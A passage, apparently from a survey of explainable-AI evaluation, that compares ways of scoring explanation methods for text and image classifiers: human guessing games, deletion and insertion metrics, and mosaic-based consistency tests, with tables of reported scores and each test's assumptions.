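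People can also help score explanations without saying what the model should have used. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, showed readers the three words or phrases that an explanation method ranked highest, without the text they came from, and asked them to guess the text's class. The method scored 1 if a reader confidently chose the class that the network had predicted, and 0.5 if the reader chose it but was unsure. Another class scored −1 or −0.5 in the same way, and "no preference" scored 0. When the network was wrong, the method therefore gained points only if the reader made the same mistake.

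The researchers picked 100 Amazon product reviews, positive or negative, and 100 abstracts of papers in computer science, mathematics or physics. The network had classified all of these texts with more than 90% confidence, but got half of each kind wrong. Three online workers judged each explanation of a review, and one graduate or postgraduate student judged each explanation of an abstract. The table shows average scores for some of the nine methods, on a scale from −1 to 1.

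| Method | Reviews, correct | Reviews, wrong | Abstracts, correct | Abstracts, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to text | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Decision trees that imitate the network | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Relevance propagation, phrases | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Relevance propagation, words | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
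| Random phrases | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

LIME did nearly as well on errors as on correct predictions. Relevance propagation, one of the best methods in the grammar test, did no better than random phrases on the misclassified reviews. The two results came from different networks and tasks, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they would lead someone choosing a method for explaining errors to opposite conclusions.

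An explanation scores well on this test if people associate its evidence with the predicted class. The words "superb", "lovely" and "perfect" will lead readers to guess "positive" whether or not the network relied on them. A method that looked up the prediction and picked the most typical words for it would score very well but reveal nothing about the network. A faithful explanation that consisted only of "Kolstad" would fail, because readers don't know what he usually writes about. The score is best understood as plausibility for the predicted class, which is still more useful for errors than plausibility for the true class.

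Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer can help a developer see the weakness behind it. It may not help someone who has to correct the answer. In another of their tasks, readers saw evidence for and against an uncertain prediction and guessed the true class. Every method scored below zero on the misclassified texts, so readers were wrong more often than right. In one case, the network had classified a computer science abstract as physics, and relevance propagation's evidence for physics included "derive policy gradients". The reader confidently corrected the network because the phrase so clearly belonged to computer science. This was not typical. On misclassified abstracts, relevance propagation with phrases scored −0.26, about the same as random phrases at −0.25.

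*Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar game for pictures, but the correct answer is the true label. A photograph is uncovered in the order of a map's scores, beginning with 5% of the pixels, until the player names the object correctly. For the tiger shark, a method would do best by first uncovering whatever distinguishes it from a hammerhead. A map that faithfully explained the error would instead first uncover whatever made the model mistake it for a hammerhead.

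### Do the scores agree?

If all these scores measured faithfulness, they should rank explanation methods in roughly the same order. Even deletion and insertion, which use the same ranking of pixels, often disagree. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) computed both for several methods on ImageNet:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
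| --- | --- | --- |
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| XRAI | 0.40 | 0.086 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.051 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.033 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.029 |

The three best methods by insertion are the three worst by deletion. Scores vary a lot from picture to picture, so small differences mean little, but the reversal has a plausible cause. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that insertion favours spread-out maps, which add useful secondary information to the blank picture early on, while deletion favours sharp ones. The paper prefers deletion because its first steps leave a picture close to the original, whereas insertion starts with a picture unlike any real photograph.

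Lu and colleagues compared their players with four automatic tests that remove or keep pixels, two of which involve retraining. The study had about 3,200 participants and used photographs of food and animals. None of the tests ranked the four explanation methods and a random baseline in the same order as the players did. Since the players were looking for the true label, this shows a gap between what helps people recognise an object and what affects a network, not that the automatic tests are wrong about the network.

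Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, checked whether a score is at least consistent with itself. They built 2 × 2 mosaics with two photographs of the target class and two of other classes. Then they measured how far the mosaics agreed on the ranking of explanation methods, using

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

where 1 means that every mosaic gives the same ranking and 0 means that the rankings are random. For the share of positive scores in the target class's photographs, α was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on all ImageNet classes, both with ResNet50. With VGG11 it stayed below 0.6. A ranking found with one network may therefore be less dependable with another.

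Different measures computed on the same mosaics usually ranked the explanation methods differently, and no method did well on all of them. B-cos put most of its positive scores in the right photographs but almost never gave negative scores to the others, so it did well on one measure and came close to zero on another. Fresz and colleagues acknowledge that the blame problem applies here too. For example, methods scored much lower on their mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog, but if a network confuses the breeds, a faithful map should highlight both.

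A high score on any one of these tests is therefore only weak evidence of faithfulness, and agreement between two tests is stronger evidence when they rely on different assumptions. For example, if the map for a wrong prediction scores well on the deletion test, the experimenter can repeat the test by deleting scattered and solid patches of the same size, to see whether the pattern of deleted pixels explains the score. The table lists each test's assumptions and how far it covers wrong predictions.

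| Test | Main assumption | Does it cover wrong predictions? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid documents | Evidence for a class comes from text with that label | Only if some sentence has the predicted label |
| Image grids | Evidence for a class lies in that class's photograph | Not as researchers have used them, and they could show only which photograph mattered |
| Disconnected grids (DiFull) | The rewired network is a fair stand-in for the original | In principle, with the same limit |
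| Verb number | The network relies on a noun with the predicted number | Yes, but some errors allow no hit |
| Deletion and insertion | Only the missing content changes the output, not the damage to the input | Yes, if the target is the predicted class |
| Deleting words to correct an error | The same, for incomplete sentences | Yes, by explaining the true class |
| Removal and retraining | New networks rely on the same features as the original | No |
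| Guessing the model's class | People connect the model's evidence with the predicted class | Yes |
| Uncovering pixels until people recognise the object | What helps people also matters to the model | No, because the answer is the true label |
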